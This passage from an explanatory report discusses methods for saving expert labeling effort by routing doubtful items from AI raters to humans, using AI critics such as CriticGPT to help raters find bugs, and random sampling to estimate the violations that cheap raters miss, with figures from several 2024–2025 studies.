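Another way to save expert time is to have a model label most items and send people only those it is likely to get wrong. Miranda and colleagues built the MultiPref dataset for *Hybrid Preferences*, a project on this kind of routing. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to two sets of human preferences, one from Anthropic's chatbot conversations and one from summaries of Reddit posts.

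1. GPT-4o, now long outdated, chose the better answer in every pair.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on those choices and ranked the pairs by how strongly its scores supported GPT-4o's choice.
3. Where the scores strongly supported the choice, they kept it. Where the scores strongly opposed it, they reversed it automatically.
4. They used human labels for a batch of the remaining doubtful pairs, starting with those most likely to be wrong.
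5. They trained a new reward model on the human labels and the most trustworthy AI labels, giving the human ones extra weight, and repeated the process.

When humans labeled 6% of the chatbot pairs, the reward model correctly predicted 89.6% of held-out human choices, up from 74.7%. For the summaries, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. Using the same number of human labels on randomly chosen pairs produced much smaller gains. Chatbots trained on the routed labels won 58.1% of comparisons against a common baseline, slightly more than the 55.7% for chatbots trained entirely on human labels, though another language model judged the comparisons.

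This is good evidence that routing can reproduce a large set of human choices cheaply. But the target was the general preferences already in the datasets, not expert judgments of whether a rule was broken. If the original raters missed a violation, a system that reproduced their choices perfectly would miss it too. To learn an expert standard, a developer would have to supply expert labels in step 4, and the 6–7% figure might not hold for those labels.

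In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested routing on a question with a firmer answer, whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini was factually accurate. Their AI checker searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences 50 times. They measured its confidence as the share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict. For the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority verdict of several crowdworkers.

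| Method | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers alone, majority verdict | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with doubtful sentences sent to crowdworkers | 89.3% |
| The same, with crowdworkers shown the AI's search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The crowdworkers were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the doubtful sentences (71.3% vs. 60.5%). Routing works only when the second raters are more accurate on the sentences sent to them. The method suits claims that a web search can settle, and would help less with conventions that crowdworkers can't look up or don't know how to apply.

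### Showing raters a model's criticism

A model can also help people find errors by pointing to them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. The same contractors then compared several criticisms of the altered code and noted whether each had caught the bug, which was easier because they already knew what it was. OpenAI used their ratings to train CriticGPT by RLHF.

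CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review, though some were unfamiliar with the software libraries involved. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human's 63% of the time.

CriticGPT's extra detections came with extra false alarms. It reported nonexistent or trivial problems far more often than people did, and longer lists of reported problems were more likely to contain both a real bug and a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many problems as the model alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than unaided contractors.

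McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, second raters confirmed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a criticism, second raters marked down only 6% of answers by a similar amount. The comparison exaggerates how much the critic helps, because the 24% covers only answers in which it reported a problem. Some raters may also have accepted a criticism because it sounded convincing.

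Jain and colleagues later measured that danger by showing different groups of crowdworkers different parts of the AI checker's output for the 280 doubtful sentences. Search results and quotations alone raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not significantly reduce it when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

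Even the best form of help stopped working as the crowdworkers gained practice. In a later round with the same pool, unaided individuals judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round, though some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters leaving the pool. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI's full output with its confidence reduced accuracy. A developer therefore needs to keep testing whether the assistance helps.

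For a convention such as neutrality, a safer design would show raters the disputed phrase, the relevant rule and the cited source, and let them decide whether the phrase breaks the rule. The test set should include compliant texts paired with unfounded criticisms, so that the developer can see how often raters accept them.

### Violations that every cheap rater overlooks

If items go to experts only when cheap raters disagree or have low confidence, a violation that every cheap rater confidently approves never reaches an expert. The two studies that Cochrane's volunteers lost in the second round are a small example.

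Jain's figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences on which the AI was confident, and these were not sent to people. Even perfect human raters could therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%.

He et al. found that models were more accurate when they agreed, so disagreement is a reasonable way to find where errors are common. But labels the models agree on can't replace expert labels. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers treated such labels as correct and used two automatic methods to revise the guide. Accuracy fell from 55.0% to 48.7% with one method and 51.2% with the other. A revision based on disagreements, also without expert help, scored 51.5%, so the lack of expert judgment probably mattered more than the choice of examples.

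The remedy is to have experts check a random sample of the items that cheap raters agreed on. Xu and colleagues did a small check of this kind, with people reviewing less than 0.1% of the data from the region where the AI labels looked most reliable. A check that small is enough to show that a model has badly misunderstood the task, but not to find a violation that occurs once in a hundred answers.

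Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 10,000 answers. Cheap raters disagree about 1,000 of them, and experts find 200 violations there. The developer then draws 300 of the remaining 9,000 at random, mixes them with the disputed answers so that experts don't know which are which, and learns that 6 contain violations. That is 2% of the sample, which suggests about 180 missed violations among the 9,000. The routing system's estimated hit rate is

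200 / (200 + 180) ≈ 53%

Without the sample, the developer would have known only about the 200. The estimate is rough: the 95% confidence interval for the missed violations runs from about 70 to 390, which puts the hit rate between 34% and 74%. Finding no violations in the sample would make a rate above 1% unlikely, because at a 1% rate a sample of 300 would contain at least one about 95% of the time, but it would not prove that there were none.

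The sample gives an estimate of how many violations were missed, but removes only six of them. To find the rest, experts can explain in the guide what the cheaper raters overlooked and have all 9,000 answers rated again. They can also add copies of the missed violations to the tests that raters must pass. A fresh random sample then shows whether the changes worked and how many compliant answers the raters now flag by mistake.

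A random check can easily miss very rare violations. In Cochrane's second round, checking a random 300 of the papers on which volunteers agreed would have had only about a 7% chance of including either of the two lost studies. If a single miss could be serious, as with a dangerous dose, experts should check a larger share of the answers in that subject, whether or not cheap raters disagree about them. The developer can still estimate the overall miss rate by weighting each checked answer by one divided by its chance of selection.

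The sample also reveals only the violations that the experts catch. *BMJ* reviewers missed about two thirds of the major errors planted in papers, and experts who missed a similar share of violations would make the routing system look far better than it is. The developer could estimate how many violations the experts miss by mixing some known ones into the sample.
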